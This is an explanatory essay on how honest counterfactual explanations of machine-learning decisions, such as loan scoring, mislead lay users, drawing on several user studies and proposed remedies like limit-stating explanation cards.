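An accurate example can mislead people who draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people a counterfactual example, and 61% drew an unsupported conclusion about which features mattered most. Telling people what an explanation leaves out reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. The errors can occur even when the provider is honest and the example has none of the faint background changes that mislead people in generated images.

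### What the income example doesn't show

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant only that an income of 57.5 would have been enough. This is true, because 2 × 57.5 − 3 × 25 = 40. But the applicant might wrongly conclude that income matters most, that debt is irrelevant, or that everyone needs an income of 57.5.

Debt has more weight than income in the lender's rule, because a change of one thousand in debt moves the score by 3 points and the same change in income moves it by 2. The example still changes income because the search scaled each change by how much the feature varies in the data.

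Debt stays at 25 in the example, but the result also depends on debt. If the applicant raised their income to 57.5 but borrowed another 1 thousand, the score would be 115 − 78 = 37, and the lender would refuse again.

The threshold of 57.5 applies only to people with a debt of 25. The income needed is 20 + 1.5 × debt, so someone with a debt of 10 needs 35 and someone with a debt of 30 needs 65. A friend with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 might apply because of the applicant's example and be refused.

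People can also misjudge whether a feature counted for or against them. Someone with an income of 70 and a debt of 50 scores −10, and an income of 95 would have been enough. They might wrongly infer that their income had lowered their score. If the average income is 60, theirs added 20 points compared with the average applicant's, and their debt lowered the score.

### How often people draw unsupported conclusions

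Most of the 200 participants in Xuan and colleagues' study knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. One was a counterfactual. For example, the model would have predicted low risk if the person's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) had been 30. The others were feature importance scores, a chart of how the prediction changed with two features, and the model's formula or decision tree.

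Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. For the counterfactual, one statement tested whether people understood the example. It could be the false statement that lowering BMI alone would have been enough. The other was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features, which was impossible to infer from the example.

For the counterfactual, 53% of people judged the first statement correctly and 39% the second. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the 39% is little better than chance at recognising what the example left out. The other 61% accepted or rejected the claim about influence, though the example supports neither answer.

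The 53% may understate how well people understood the example. The statement about BMI is false only if the example is the smallest change that would have worked. Someone who didn't assume this had a good reason to answer that they couldn't tell, but the researchers counted that answer as an error.

People recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly better than those of the other three explanations. The chart of two features was the easiest to read, with 85% correct, but people were worse at noticing what it left out. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy are also more misleading. That is plausible, but the study used different statements for each explanation, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

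Three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, later interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026). All nine understood which changes a counterfactual suggested, but seven assumed that the features it changed were the most important. Four used the direction of a change to infer whether the feature had counted for or against the applicant. One reasoned that a feature that had to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before", the same mistake as in the case of the applicant earning 70.

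The interviewees rarely concluded that the information was missing. Instead, they reasoned from assumptions about how the explanation worked. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how sensible people reach a wrong answer.

### From the model to the world

People may also treat an example about a model as evidence about what causes what. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes an experiment in which 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Another group also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors. For example, they read that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about an AI.

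The other factors included an advanced degree, a smart watch and a penthouse apartment. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each one as a way for Tom to raise his salary. People who had read the counterfactuals gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, though the effect was small. But their expectations of how well the factors predict salary didn't differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the AI's prediction (p = 0.36). The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about causes but not about correlations.

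A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a warning. Half of the participants read that correlation doesn't show causation. For those who saw counterfactuals, the warning added that the explanations described correlations the AI had found, not what caused higher salaries. In this group, the warning significantly weakened people's recommendations (p = 0.01), which no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The warning made no significant difference in the other groups.

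The warning may not have removed all of the AI's influence, because in this experiment people who saw only the prediction also differed from the control group (p = 0.02). Participants saw the warning again just before they answered, so the experiment shows that people respond to a reminder but doesn't show whether they would remember it later. Tom also couldn't learn from a general warning that a degree is more likely to help him than an office plant.

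### Assumptions behind acting on an example

Anyone who acts on an example has to make further assumptions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook and often false.

A person may wrongly believe that one feature can change while everything else stays the same. For example, a loan applicant could raise their income by changing jobs, which would reset their length of employment, or by waiting for a raise, which would increase it. If the lender counts both features, the applicant may still be rejected after moving to a job with the suggested income, or may be approved after a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.

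In the lending case, income and debt can affect each other in a similar way. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 57.5 thousand but has to borrow 6 thousand for a car to get there. Their score falls from 25 to 115 − 93 = 22. If they had instead got a 5 thousand raise and used 2 thousand of it to pay down debt, they would have scored 110 − 69 = 41 and got the loan.

Another assumption is that equal numerical changes are equally hard to make. Because searches scale features by the lender's own data, a year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for another. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person for reasons unrelated to effort. A search for easy changes can also lead people to believe they controlled the outcome when it depended largely on something like race.

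People also assume that the model will stay the same, although lenders regularly retrain their models. Even an unchanged model may not behave as people expect. It might favour applicants who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who waits too long could miss the target. The decision may also have more than two possible outcomes, so an applicant who learns how to get a loan at a high interest rate may never find out how to get a cheaper one.

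*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant who learns that she could get a loan by raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year. Her plan assumes the advice will still hold when she is 34, and she would probably also expect any balance above $14,000 to be enough. The changed example guarantees neither, and both can be false if the model has an irregular decision boundary.

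### What the technical replies leave unsolved

Causal models describe how features affect one another, so a search can account for the side effects of a change instead of assuming that features change independently. For example, a causal model might estimate that the refused applicant will pay off 0.2 thousand of debt for every extra thousand of income. Each thousand of income then adds 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 points to the score, and a raise of about 5.8 thousand would be enough. But if the applicant instead borrows 0.2 thousand more for every extra thousand of income, each thousand adds only 1.4 points, and they would need a raise of about 10.7 thousand.

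The quality of the advice therefore depends on the causal model, which someone has to know or estimate from data. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show that even a correct causal model may not be enough if circumstances change while the person is acting. In their simulations, the classifier stayed fixed but people's features followed a trend over time. The stronger the trend, the more often the recommended changes failed, even with methods designed to be robust. Their own method accounts for the trend and its recommendations stay valid longer, but it needs a good forecast of the trend.

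A simpler approach is to state the values of other features along with the change, which the definition of counterfactual explanations in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) allows. An applicant who reads that an income of 57.5 is enough with a debt of 25 has less reason to think debt is irrelevant.

A system can avoid assuming that equal changes are equally hard by letting people set limits on what they would change, or by learning their preferences from their choices, as Choudhury and colleagues did. But people may not think of every constraint. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender would need to know things like an applicant's health and family plans to give really suitable advice, and collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. Constraints can also reinforce a misunderstanding, because an applicant who rules out changing their debt will see only examples that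 change income, and may forget that they ruled out debt themselves.

Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the lender has since retrained its model. This would keep the applicant's effort from being wasted, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that everybody needs an income of 57.5.

### Confidence without accuracy

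People may also be confident in these wrong beliefs. In the study with 200 people, participants who failed to notice that information was missing were generally more confident than those who noticed. The difference was significant for feature importance and for the model's formula or decision tree, but not for counterfactuals.

That study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that explanations raised confidence. The experiment in which people predicted GPT-4's answers is better evidence, because the explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. Kölmel and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their test scores and found that the ratings can be just as misleading.

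Explanations don't always make people more confident, though. In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, people who read counterfactuals were less confident in their judgments about what predicts salary than the control group was. In the second, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

### Stating the limits

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating what people can and cannot conclude from it. On their sample card, they advise a loan applicant with no savings to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. They also include information that a single example could not show. The advice will work only if the applicant doesn't also open a checking account, which someone might easily do on the same visit to the bank. Housing doesn't affect the decision, but a change of job might.

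To write such a card, the provider has to work out how far each feature can vary before the advice fails. The range may be too small for the advice to be useful, but the applicant would at least know that. The case for the cards rests on mathematical proofs and a legal analysis, not on tests with applicants.

*Explanation Navigator* tested whether stating an explanation's limits helps, although it didn't use counterfactuals. Its 316 participants saw either feature importance scores or curves showing how an applicant's score would change as each feature varied. One group saw only the explanation and a short description. A second group could ask questions of a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't provide an answer and why. A third group's chatbot also showed them a different explanation that could provide the answer.

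Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information. The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Support before the test | Feature importance | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

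Among people who saw feature importance scores, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot, so chatbot users had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. More than three-quarters of the questions they asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the chatbots may have told many of them the answers to similar test questions a few minutes earlier.

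Every group that received the second explanation was also told the limits of the first, so the experiment can't show whether people need both the second explanation and the statement of limits. In the interviews, extra explanations alone often failed. One person read about feature importance and still thought the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

Stating the limits of explanations also made them less appealing. People rated feature importance scores as less detailed when the chatbot only pointed out what the scores lacked. A provider that relied on customer ratings might therefore drop the warnings. A chatbot also depends on people asking the right questions, and an applicant who is sure debt is irrelevant has no reason to ask about it.

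### More examples, or a prediction first

Additional examples help if they contradict the mistaken belief. The debt-20 example shows the applicant that debt matters, and comparing it with the income example shows that a thousand of debt counts for more than a thousand of income. But it doesn't correct the belief that everyone needs an income of 57.5. The lender could correct that belief by showing that it would approve someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 10.

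*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing a second explanation that adds new information but has enough in common with the first for people to connect the two. The same approach could work for choosing examples. However, Barocas and colleagues warn that enough examples would reveal the whole model, which many companies want to keep secret. More examples can also mislead people. In the internship experiments, some people thought the two examples were the only options.

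Asking people to predict a decision before they see it could reveal what they wrongly believe. For example, the lender could ask an applicant whether it would approve the friend with an income of 60 and a debt of 30. An applicant who thinks an income of 57.5 is enough for everyone would say yes, and would then learn that the friend scores only 30. Research on misconceptions, which Xuan and colleagues used to design their chatbot, suggests that people revise a belief more readily when they see both why it is wrong and a correct alternative.

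There is little evidence on whether making a prediction first helps people understand an AI. In the drink-driving experiment, every group made predictions before seeing the right answers, so we can't tell whether this helped. In the exercise experiment, choosing first brought no significant gain over ordinary explanations, but that experiment tested people's skill at choosing exercises, not their understanding of the AI. A direct test would show everyone the same examples, ask only half the people to predict the decisions first, and then compare how well both groups predict the model's decisions on new cases.
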